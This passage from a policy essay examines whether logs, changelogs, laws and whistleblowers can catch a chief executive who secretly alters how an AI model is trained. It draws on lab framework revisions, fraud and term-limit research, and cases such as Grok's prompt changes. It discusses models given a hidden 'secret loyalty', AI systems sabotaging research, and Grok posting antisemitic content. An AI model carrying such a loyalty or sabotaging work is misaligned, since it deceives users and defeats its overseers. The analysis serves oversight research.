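Anthropic published the new text and a changelog each time, but its summaries were sometimes less complete. In March 2025 its web page described "minor updates" and mentioned a new commitment to reconsider its capability thresholds, but not the commitment it had dropped, which the changelog did list. The page offers marked-up comparisons for several small revisions but not for the large rewrites of October 2024 and February 2026, so readers have to compare those texts themselves.

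The May 2025 change matters most for training integrity. Anthropic called it "a minor revision" and made it by amending a footnote. In the policy's changelog, the company argued that someone seeking help with a biological or chemical weapon would more likely get around a model's safeguards than steal its weights, and that few employees could steal them. It saw AI systems sabotaging research on their own as the main danger in automated AI research. These are reasons not to worry much about insiders stealing a model, but they don't cover an insider who secretly changes how the company trains one.

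Anthropic first applied the standard eight days later, to Claude Opus 4. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, soon objected in public that the company had quietly lowered its requirements at the last minute. An outsider noticed even a footnote, which counts in favour of publishing changes. But he knew the policy well, and a casual reader would not have learned from the company's own description that the change was important.

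A log that covers only the controls themselves would miss changes to when they apply. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate AI research, companies have controls that apply even to their chief executives. Its own requirement for outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports depends on the same threshold. Anthropic revised the definition of that threshold in April 2026, after readers pointed out unclear wording, and again in July. The July version clarifies that if overall progress were steady or slowing, a dramatic boost from AI tools would not by itself meet the test based on the pace of progress. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement but had found this hard to define.

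The July change to Risk Reports also shows the problem with a fixed number of readers, which is that their share of the staff falls as the company grows, without anyone editing the policy. If a company grows from 4,000 people to 8,000, 200 readers fall from 5 per cent of the staff to 2.5 per cent. The other staff with regular clearance still receive a minimally redacted version, and the same update requires Anthropic to disclose when it redacts the public version.

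Anthropic explained the February 2026 rewrite at greater length than most of its edits. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who worked on the original idea with METR in 2023, also explained at length what such policies were meant to achieve and why they needed to change. GovAI found the new reports valuable for transparency, though they still relied largely on the company's own account. It worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments, but it also thought being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments Anthropic wouldn't follow.

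In April 2025, OpenAI promised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that if it adjusted its requirements because of a rival, it would say so publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. This is a useful design for an exemption because the company has to announce that it is using it. Fortune (2025) reported the framework changes the next day and noted that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk".

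*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review, warned readers not to rely on the framework's appendix as a changelog because it was incomplete. Another review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the new structure more sensible and praised the framework's attention to models that misbehave inside the company. But it argued that the framework committed OpenAI to little because it rarely specified how certain the company had to be that its safeguards worked.

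In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework again. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model might reach the framework's "critical" level for cyberattacks. Announcing a rewrite in advance gives observers time to save the old version and decide which parts they would object to losing. As of September 28, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework for the safety documentation it wants before major training runs continue.

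Software can detect edits that people miss. ConductAtlas (2026), an automated tracker, keeps dated copies and fingerprints of companies' policy pages. On August 11, 2026, it reported an update to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, but the only change was to an article featured on the web page. Eight days later, it found that OpenAI had reorganised its safety page and replaced the featured link to its April 2025 framework with newer material. Neither alert shows that OpenAI weakened a control, so someone still has to work out which changes matter.

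### What the law requires when a framework changes

California's SB 53 makes some of this disclosure compulsory. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its rules on frameworks apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train the most computationally demanding models. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which requires these companies to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If they make a "material modification", they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

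The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the statute does not define "material modification". A company that judged each of ten 5 per cent cuts separately might decide that none was material. A company could also act under a new rule during the 30 days, before outsiders see it. By contrast, Anthropic's policy commits it to publishing changes on or before the day they take effect.

SB 53 also prohibits a company from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This could give some legal force to published statements about controls. Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

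The EU code goes further on small edits. Signatories commit to recording every framework update in a changelog, with a version number, a date, and an explanation of how and why the framework changed. They also give the AI Office, the EU body that oversees such models, an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the update. At least once a year, they assess whether the framework is adequate and record any failures to follow it. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the code is voluntary and that companies can meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act in other ways. Those obligations took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them starts on August 2, 2026.

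OpenAI responded to both sets of rules in May 2026 with a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It commits the company to publishing material changes and the reasons for them within 30 days, and to presenting them to a board committee and the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight". Executives, among others, can propose changes. OpenAI (2026) says that its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic also uses separate documents where the law differs from its voluntary policy. The legal duty to explain a change may therefore not cover every safety practice a company has announced.

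SB 53 covers little of what happens inside the company. It requires a framework to describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification", including by insiders. But the description can be general, so a company could change who signs for a dataset without revising it. A chief executive with the power to approve a modification could also argue that it was authorised.

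## What studies show about noticing and reporting gradual or excused changes

A tripwire works only if somebody notices the breach and tells others. Gradual weakening of controls works best if watchers overlook small steps or accept plausible excuses for them. Researchers have studied this behaviour in laboratories, in corporate fraud and in presidential politics, but none of these studies involved AI training controls.

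### Small steps and a jar of pennies

*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) provides the most direct experimental evidence that gradual weakening can go unnoticed, but one of its two authors no longer supports it. Participants saw photographs of a jar of pennies, each with an estimate of the money inside. They had to either reject the estimate or approve it by signing a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10 per cent. The jar always held about $10. One group saw estimates of about $10 for ten rounds, then a jump to $14. The other group saw estimates rise by about 40 cents a round to $14. Both groups then judged the same inflated estimates for six rounds.

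The payments put participants in roughly the position of an auditor who wants to keep a client. They received 4 per cent of any estimate they approved and nothing for one they rejected. A computer checked a random one in ten decisions and fined them $5 if they had approved an estimate that was wrong by more than 10 per cent. Approving a $14 estimate that was this inaccurate therefore earned 56 cents against an expected fine of 50 cents, so dishonesty was slightly profitable.

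The first study had 76 participants, most of them students. Those who saw the gradual rise approved 52 per cent of the inflated estimates, compared with 24 per cent for those who saw the jump. In a second study, with 74 participants, the gradual group approved 43 per cent of the estimates in the first two inflated rounds and the other group approved 12 per cent. Participants then estimated the money themselves and earned more for accurate answers. The average estimate was $11.14 in the gradual group and $10.23 in the other, which suggests that the slow rise had shifted people's judgement a little.

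In the first study, approval among people who saw the sudden jump rose from 3 per cent in the first inflated round to 37 per cent in the last. If that result were sound, it would weaken the case for tripwires, because even an obvious breach would start to look acceptable after a few repetitions.

These results are now very weak evidence. In 2023 an investigation at Harvard Business School found that Gino had committed research misconduct in four papers other than the 2009 one, and Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025. Gino denies wrongdoing. On Many Co-Authors, a website about the papers that Gino wrote with others, Bazerman reported that she was involved in collecting the data for all four of the 2009 paper's studies and that he never had the raw data. In February 2025 he added that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, that it had not confirmed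 the original result, and that he no longer stood by the paper's claims.

Missing raw data is a serious problem here because the arguments over Gino's other work depend on individual rows. Gow (2023), in *The Gino-Colada Affair*, reran the analysis of one disputed experiment without six contested cases, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

One failed replication removes the best experimental support for the claim that people notice gradual change less easily than sudden change, though it doesn't prove that they notice both equally easily.

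*The Slippery Slope* (2015) examines whether people's own conduct gradually worsens. Big Think quotes researchers describing an experiment of this kind, in which people solved problems for money over three rounds. In the last round, when each problem was worth $2.50, 60 per cent of those who could have cheated for small sums in the earlier rounds cheated, compared with about 30 per cent of those who had no earlier chance to cheat.

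This concerns the person who breaks the rule, not the person watching, so it can't replace the jar experiment. It is relevant to a leader who weakens controls without planning to misuse the result. A chief executive who has spent a year granting small exemptions may find a large one easier to justify. Reeck (2025) notes in *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* that research suggests people are less ready to set aside their moral standards when the consequences of a selfish act are more noticeable. A company could easily apply this by having anyone who requests an exemption write down what could go wrong.

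The argument from gradual weakening can hold without the jar experiment, because in the models of democratic backsliding, citizens see each step clearly and still allow it.

### When chance can take the blame

In the dictator game, one person decides how to divide a sum of money with another, who has no say. Many people give away exactly half. Andreoni and Bernheim (2009), in *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm*, argue that a taste for fairness can't fully explain how people play, and that people also like to be seen as fair.

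To test this, they changed the game so that chance sometimes set the division, and the recipient couldn't tell whether chance or the dictator had set it. Dictators then chose selfishly more often. According to Collins's summary in *Reputation*, offers depended on whether the recipient would infer that they came from the dictator.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly blame decreases. Suppose 20 per cent of dictators would keep everything, and chance imposes the same outcome in some share of games.

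| Share of games in which chance decides | Probability that the dictator is responsible when the recipient gets nothing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 25% | 38% |
| 75% | 6% |

In the last row, a selfish dictator can keep the money and almost everyone will assume it was bad luck. Some people who would have shared the money in the first row will be tempted to keep it, which is the change in behaviour Andreoni and Bernheim observed. Routine exemptions protect a dishonest leader in a similar way, because most of the people who seek them are honest.

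The experiment also gives the tripwire view some support. The prospect of being identified makes dictators more generous, even though the recipient cannot punish them for an unfair division. A record could therefore restrain some leaders even if nobody is likely to act on it.

The experiment is only partly comparable to a pretext, because it created doubt about who had made the choice, while a pretext creates doubt about why a known person made it. The closest parallel in AI is a model that turns out to favour the company's chief executive. The executive can blame an accident of training, as the dictator in the experiment could blame chance, unless the training log contains evidence of an order.

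The stakes are also much higher for a chief executive who tampers with a model, because exposure could end a career and perhaps lead to prison, rather than just a stranger's disapproval. That should make the executive more reluctant to act openly, but it also makes a good excuse more valuable.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

Research on fraud involves real executives and large sums, but it can't isolate causes as an experiment can. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examines 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. The cases come from shareholder lawsuits, with weak claims filtered out. Almost none of the lawsuits reached a verdict, so some cases may have involved negligence rather than fraud.

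For each case they searched about 800 news articles to find out who had started the exposure. This was not always the person who became famous for it. They credit the exposure of Enron to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not to Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower.

They separated the cases that a company's own governance exposed. The table lists the main sources of exposure in the other 152, each with a rough counterpart for AI training.

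| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases | Possible counterpart for AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17% | Engineers, approvers and security staff |
| Short sellers, who profit if a share price falls | 14.5% | None obvious |
| Financial analysts | 14% | Outside researchers who test models |
| News media | 13% | News media |
| Industry regulators | 13% | Bodies such as the EU's AI Office |
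| Auditors | 10.5% | Outside auditors of the training log |
| The Securities and Exchange Commission | 7% | None obvious |

No single group dominates, which supports sending a record to several kinds of watcher. Auditors and the financial regulator together exposed fewer than one case in five, which is a reason not to rely on the official watchers.

Dyck and colleagues estimate that potential whistleblowers without direct access to inside information were 15 percentage points less likely to expose a fraud. Employees often learn about misconduct through their ordinary work, while outsiders have to search for it. Giving outsiders copies of a training log would make that search easier.

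Financial rewards also encouraged reporting. Under American law, someone who reveals a fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 per cent of the money it recovers. Such cases are common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds there, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. An engineer who reported an override at an AI company could qualify for such a reward only if the company had also defrauded the government, perhaps by selling it a model that the company knew had a secret loyalty.

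Of the employee whistleblowers whose names became public, 82 per cent alleged that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their responsibilities. This is a small group, apparently 14 people out of 17. In the detailed results, 37 per cent of employee whistleblowers hid their identity, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as 45 per cent. Since all of these people had decided that speaking up was worthwhile, those who stayed silent may have expected even worse consequences.

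Auditors also had a reason to stay quiet. Half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client soon afterwards, compared with about 15 per cent of auditors when somebody else exposed it. An AI company that chooses and pays the auditor of its own training log would create the same incentive.

After a 2002 auditing standard gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud, the share of cases they exposed rose from 6 to 24 per cent. The standard may explain only part of the increase, because the Enron and WorldCom scandals had just made everyone more alert. A new law that protected employees from retaliation had no detectable effect. On this evidence, giving watchers a duty or a reward for reporting does more than promising to protect them.

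### How much fraud stays hidden

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates the share of corporate frauds that go undetected. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of large American companies until it collapsed after the Enron scandal. New auditors, journalists and investors then examined its former clients with unusual suspicion. Dyck and colleagues compared how often frauds that began before the scandal were detected at those companies and at others.

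Suppose this scrutiny revealed fraud at 3 per cent of Andersen's former clients, while ordinary scrutiny revealed it at 1 per cent of other companies. If fraud was equally common in both groups, ordinary scrutiny missed at least two thirds of it, and probably more, because even the suspicious auditors wouldn't have found everything. The method depends on Andersen's clients having been no more dishonest than other companies, an assumption that earlier accounting research supports.

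The paper's best estimate is that a third of frauds come to light in normal times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 24 to 45 per cent. Two other measures, based on all securities fraud lawsuits and on Securities and Exchange Commission enforcement releases, each give about half. All three figures are upper limits on the share of frauds that come to light.

Under the deterrence formula, a one-third chance of exposure and punishment should deter any leader who would lose more than twice what they stood to gain. Yet Dyck and colleagues estimate that 10 per cent of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. Some leaders of these companies presumably expect a mild punishment or misjudge the odds, while others may have drifted into fraud without weighing the risks.

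Combining the two papers also gives a rough check on the witness calculation, in which each person who knew of an override had a 10 per cent chance of reporting it. Employees exposed 27 of the 216 frauds, or 12.5 per cent. If only a third of all frauds come to light, employees expose about 4 per cent of the total. Dyck and colleagues think few frauds can happen without several employees knowing. If five know about a typical fraud and decide independently, each has less than a 1 per cent chance of exposing it.

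That figure understates how often people speak up because it leaves out complaints that a company resolved internally, secret tips to journalists, and employees who would have come forward if someone else hadn't done so first. Even so, it is much closer to the 1 per cent assumed for people who believe a cover story than to the 10 per cent assumed for people who know what they have witnessed. Of the numbers in this research, it is probably the strongest evidence against the tripwire view.

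The figure could be higher or lower for secret loyalties than for fraud. A company that invents profits may eventually run out of cash, whereas a secret loyalty can stay hidden without losing anyone money. But an engineer can recognise a missing signature without accounting knowledge. Late exposure is also a bigger problem with a secret loyalty, because three years may be too late to act, while money can still be recovered from a fraud exposed after that long.

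### Presidents who try to outstay their terms

A presidential term limit is the closest of these parallels to a tripwire, because it is a clear, public rule that a powerful leader has reason to break. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) examined 234 occasions since 2000 when a president's term was due to expire, across 106 countries, and found 60 attempts to get around the limit. About a third of presidents who reached the end of their term made such an attempt, or about half if the strongest democracies are excluded.

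All of them used some legal procedure to change or avoid the rule instead of simply ignoring the constitution. The last column of the table gives an analogy with a training-integrity control.

| Main route | Attempts | Share that succeeded | Analogy in an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 60% | Ask the board to change the rule |
| Install a loyal successor | 6 | 33% | Have a subordinate act instead |
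| Have the courts reinterpret the limit | 6 | 83% | Have the legal team decide that the rule doesn't apply |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 100% | Replace the whole safety framework |
| Delay the election | 3 | 67% or 100% (the essay gives both) | Postpone the audit |

Both sides can use these results. A clear rule forced leaders who wanted to stay in office to act formally and publicly, and about a third of them failed. Versteeg and colleagues found that popular resistance caused most of the failures. They explain that an amendment is highly visible and gives opponents something to mobilise around, which is very close to the argument for tripwires. In Zambia, President Chiluba's supporters campaigned hard for an amendment, but he withdrew his support the day before the bill was due in parliament, when he realised it might fail.

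But two thirds of the attempts succeeded, and the leaders succeeded by changing or reinterpreting the limit rather than breaking it. Routes that needed less public agreement also seem to have worked better. Reinterpreting the limit or restarting the count succeeded in 10 of 11 attempts, while amendments succeeded in 24 of 40. These numbers are small, and presidents choose their own route. A president who already controls the courts will use them, so the high success rate may reflect the president's power more than the method.

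Courts rarely stopped presidents from trying to stay in office beyond their term limits. Colombia's Constitutional Court, which blocked President Uribe from seeking a third term, was the only national court to succeed, while Niger's tried and failed. In 30 per cent of the cases where the president managed to stay, the courts helped. This suggests that an AI company should worry about any review body whose members the chief executive can choose.

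The figures probably understate deterrence, because they include only leaders who took concrete steps. Ghana's former president Jerry Rawlings said he had wanted to stay in office but didn't try because he knew he would fail. Versteeg and colleagues reasonably don't count this as an attempt, but it is the result a working tripwire should produce. Nobody knows how many of the presidents who left on time had made the same calculation.

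The parallel is weakest on detection. Everyone knows when a president should leave, and a president can't secretly remain in office, so the study tests how people respond to an evasion they can see, not whether they would notice a hidden one. The resistance came from political parties, unions, students and clergy. A company has few groups as independent as these, and its staff may never learn that a rule has changed.

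### What is known about staff at AI companies

There is less direct evidence from AI companies. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports employees who raise concerns about AI, developed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers the concerns people could raise, what stops them and which channels they could use. AIWI plans to publish a report. Because participation is voluntary and people can skip any question, including which company they work for, the survey is better suited to learning what discourages people from reporting than to estimating how many would report an override.

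Interviews suggest that some employees are discouraged from reporting before they have a concern to report. According to *Call on AI Companies*, a 2025 appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, many current and former insiders did not know, understand or trust their employer's reporting system. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Such consequences would be hard to prove, so expecting them gives an employee a reason to stay quiet even if the company promises never to fire whistleblowers.

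Companies describe their systems more favourably. In a July survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI pointed to a public policy, xAI said it had a private one that applied only to its own employees, and Zhipu AI chose not to answer. In November, all four companies whose answers the institute listed said they protected people who reported in good faith without being certain of a violation. An engineer who found a log entry with a missing signature and no explanation would need this protection. But these are the companies' own answers, so they don't show whether staff believe them.

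The reporting channel also affects who learns of a report. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI's channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. An employee who used them to report the chief executive would be relying on people who work for the chief executive.

In 2026 AIWI published a collection of cases in which people had raised concerns, 6 of them named and 16 anonymous. The collection shows that some insiders speak up, but it includes only those who did, so it can't show how many others stayed silent.

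Leaders may overestimate how willing their staff are to report problems. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* describes a survey of 2,400 executives and employees at businesses in general, not AI developers. Three in ten employees did not feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behaviour internally, while 90 per cent of executives believed staff were comfortable raising concerns. If heads of AI companies make the same mistake, they will overestimate the chance that someone reports an override. This would help to deter them from overriding controls, but if one did so anyway, fewer people would report it than that leader expected.

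## Whether anyone can and does act on a visible override

Even a prompt, accurate report of an override helps only if the people who receive it can respond before the damage becomes permanent. In several cases in American politics and at AI companies, a contested decision became public almost at once, with very different results.

### How much time a response has

Count the days from the moment a chief executive bypasses a control. Let N be the days until a watcher notices and understands the override, D the days the watchers then take to decide what to do, and A the days they take to do it. If the override becomes irreversible after R days, they can prevent the harm only when

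N + D + A < R

Suppose a company will release a model 21 days after its chief executive adds an unapproved dataset to the training data. An auditor spots the log entry on day 9, the board takes 5 days to meet and vote, and engineers need 4 days to restore the last approved weights. They finish on day 18, three days before the release. If the board instead asks a law firm to investigate for six weeks, the company will release the model before the board reads the findings.

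R is often hard to determine. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall weights that the public has downloaded. If the altered model has already generated training data for its successor, the company has to examine the successor as well. The chief executive can also shorten R by bringing the release forward.

Watchers have more time to notice an override if they can decide and act on it quickly. In the earlier example, they had a 5 per cent chance each day of noticing and understanding a suspicious entry. If they then need 9 days to decide and act, they must notice it within the first 12 of the 21 days, and their chance of doing so is 46 per cent. If the company's rules automatically suspend a release when a signature is missing, deciding and acting might take 3 days, which would raise the chance to 60 per cent without any extra monitoring.

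A response that comes too late to save the model can still punish the leader, so it may have some deterrent value.

### Two public dismissals in Washington

In 1973 Archibald Cox, a special prosecutor in the US Justice Department, was investigating the Watergate burglary and the White House's part in covering it up. He had a court order for President Nixon's secret tape recordings. A department regulation allowed the attorney general to remove Cox only for "extraordinary improprieties". On October 20, Nixon told Attorney General Elliot Richardson to dismiss him anyway. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left. The next in line, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox.

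The White House announced all this the same evening and said Cox was dismissed because he had disobeyed an instruction to stop seeking the tapes through the courts. Hundreds of thousands of people sent telegrams, and members of Congress introduced impeachment resolutions. Three days later Nixon agreed to hand over the tapes, and on November 1 the government named a new special prosecutor. Nixon resigned the following August, 293 days after the dismissal.

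The regulation worked much as the tripwire view predicts. It couldn't stop a president who found a willing subordinate, but he lost his two most senior law officers in one evening, and the reason was plain to everyone. The Justice Department then tried to make the record look proper by abolishing the regulation on October 23 and backdating the change to October 21. It soon issued a nearly identical regulation. In November a federal judge called this a ruse and ruled the dismissal illegal.

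Nixon's opponents also had power, since the opposing party controlled both houses of Congress and a court had already ordered him to produce the tapes. They were lucky to have time to act, too. If Nixon had destroyed the tapes that weekend, outrage could not have recovered them.

President Trump removed about 17 inspectors general on January 24, 2025, just as visibly but with far milder consequences. Inspectors general audit and investigate federal departments from within, so they resemble the internal audit team that Gomez and colleagues propose for AI companies. A 2022 law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed, case-specific reasons before removing one. Congress received no such notice, and the emails to the inspectors general cited "changing priorities". Within days the most senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote to ask for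 the missing reasons.

Eight of the inspectors general sued. On September 24, 243 days after the removals, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the president had broken the law. But she declined to reinstate them, because he could give the proper notice and remove them again 30 days later.

This case is discouraging for the tripwire view because the law had most of the features a designer of tripwires would want. It drew a clear line, required a waiting period and written reasons, and named a recipient whom the president could not dismiss. N was close to zero. But the president's party controlled Congress, which did not force him to reverse his decision, and the court could do little once he had skipped the waiting period.

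A two-signature rule has the same weakness if the chief executive chooses the signers. A board that finds a missing signature might only send the dataset back for someone to sign.

### Three cases at AI companies

The board overseeing OpenAI had more formal power than the chief executive, Sam Altman, and used it to dismiss him on November 17, 2023, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nobody has shown that Altman bypassed a control on training, so the case is evidence only about whether a board can keep such a decision from being reversed.

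OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman but could not keep him out. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and three directors focused on the safety of advanced AI lost their seats, according to Fortune (2024). Many of the employees also had a financial stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion.

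The directors had given no examples of what Altman had concealed, so staff and investors had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation without details. A signed record of a specific breach would have given the board evidence to show them, though perhaps not enough to outweigh their financial interest in the shares. In March 2024, almost four months after the staff had decided the outcome, a law firm's review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, and concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

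The cases at xAI concern Grok's prompt, the written instructions that the model reads before it answers. Changing a prompt involves no training, and engineers can reverse the change in minutes. In February 2025, users found that Grok's prompt told it to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had made the change without asking. On May 14, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. The next day, the company said that someone, whom it did not name, had changed the prompt at about 3:15 a.m., violating its policies and bypassing its review process.

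That explanation would fit either a rogue engineer or an order from a senior executive, and outsiders had no log they could use to tell which it was. As a remedy, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

The published file of Grok's instructions helped outsiders, but it didn't show them everything Grok was given. They found an instruction to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. In July they saw xAI add a line telling Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them, and then remove it after Grok posted antisemitic messages. That line looked suspicious, but in a fuller explanation several days later, xAI blamed other instructions in code that fed the bot.

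Grok 4 tended to look up Musk's opinions, but the programmer Simon Willison examined the model's instructions and found none telling it to do so. This suggests that the cause lay in its training, and xAI published no comparable record of that training.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026, which bears on whether watchers can keep their jobs. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team. When the news broke on October 1, OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. OpenAI also described a pattern of misconduct.

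Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied a week later in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. They deny leaking to the press and say they acted within the norms of the time. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports the reasons two of them say they were given. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator investigating the break-in. He says the company told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Wang says the company objected to her opening an executive's email. According to the letter, she had access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes.

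Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, senior staff supported this work, and Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing documents. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company did not publicly give specific reasons.

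Either account could be true, or both could be partly true. OpenAI's records could settle some of the disagreement. An IT ticket would show whether Wang had asked for her access to be removed, and a mail log would show when she opened the message. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep such records private, but without them, the people deciding whether to trust its account can't check it.

The uncertainty could discourage people from speaking even if OpenAI's account is right, because a colleague who can't tell whether the three were dismissed for carelessness or for speaking openly has reason to say less to outsiders. If the dismissals halved each person's chance of reporting, the chance that at least one of the four witnesses in the earlier calculation would report would fall from 34 to 19 per cent.

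| Case | Reason given | Early response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nixon dismisses Cox, 1973 | Cox disobeyed an instruction | Nixon agrees to hand over the tapes after 3 days | Nixon resigns after 293 days |
| Trump removes inspectors general, 2025 | "Changing priorities" | Two senators ask for reasons within days | A court finds the removals unlawful after 243 days but reinstates nobody |
| OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, 2023 | Lack of candour | Most staff threaten to leave within days | Altman returns within 5 days |
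| Someone changes Grok's prompt, May 2025 | An unauthorised change | xAI explains after a day | xAI publishes its prompts, but Grok misbehaves again in July |
| OpenAI dismisses three researchers, 2026 | Mishandled information | The researchers publish a letter after a week | The two sides still disagree about the reasons |

In all of these cases, noticing the override was easier than acting on it. The strongest responses came from people who could withhold something the decision-makers needed, such as Congress's support or the staff's labour. But five cases chosen because they are well known can't show how often people act on an override. Any such sample leaves out overrides that stayed hidden, and small ones that a board quietly corrected rarely make the news. None of the five is a confirmed case of a chief executive secretly changing a model's training.

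### Directors and the people who choose them

At most companies the board can dismiss the chief executive, so its independence matters. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 before the company sold shares to the public, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

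The chief executive, Dario Amodei, is one of the seven founders and can't direct their share alone. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), if no majority of the founders agrees, the share's votes split in the same way as the public shareholders' votes. The share lapses once the arrangement has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's power has no expiry date. Its four current members include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, and a fifth seat is empty.

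Formally, then, trustees with no financial stake could replace directors who tolerated an override, and the new board could dismiss the chief executive. But the trustees would first have to learn of the override. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that the filing gives the trust no authority over daily management. The trustees would therefore depend on reports from executives, staff or auditors.

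The founders may also be able to overrule the trust if the employees join them, as Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That would make it harder for the trust to remove an executive whom the staff admire, roughly the position OpenAI's board was in. It would also give employees a reason to insist on seeing the evidence before they take sides.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors, has a more specific power to halt the release of a model. This power comes from conditions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware attached to the company's restructuring in October 2025. Once the committee decides to halt a release, it needs almost no time to act. The conditions may not be permanent, though. Fortune (2026) quotes an observer who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement to help it sell shares.

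Ordinary shareholders in Anthropic have too few votes to intervene, but a stock market listing brings scrutiny from short sellers and the Securities and Exchange Commission, two of the watchers in Dyck and colleagues' research on fraud. Short sellers profit only if they can persuade other investors, so they have a reason to publish what they find.

### Staff and the law that protects them

In 2023, OpenAI employees showed they could reverse a board's decision in less than a week. They can also organise without a crisis. Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees among the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, a 2026 petition about slowing automated AI development.

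Employees' power depends on the company needing them. Davidson told AXRP that a military regime in Ghana gave up power because so much of society was dissatisfied with its rule. He expects capable AI to weaken this check, because a leader could use it to replace people who refuse to cooperate. A walkout by 700 researchers would frighten a chief executive less if AI systems could do most of the researchers' work.

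California's SB 53 protects some AI employees who report concerns to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers. They must reasonably believe that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger linked to a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk largely by scale, with thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An engineer who finds an unapproved dataset of 5,000 examples may struggle to connect it to harm on that scale. It would be easier to show that the company made a false statement about following its own safety framework.

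SB 53's special protection is also limited to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The second signer on a training dataset might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect a signer who reported a suspected violation of the law to the government, but breaking an internal rule may not be illegal.

Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must update the person who made a report every month and inform officers and directors every quarter, excluding any officer or director accused in the report. That exclusion is valuable when the accused is the chief executive. But a company that did only the minimum could take almost three months to tell the board about a report, far longer than the 21 days in the earlier example.

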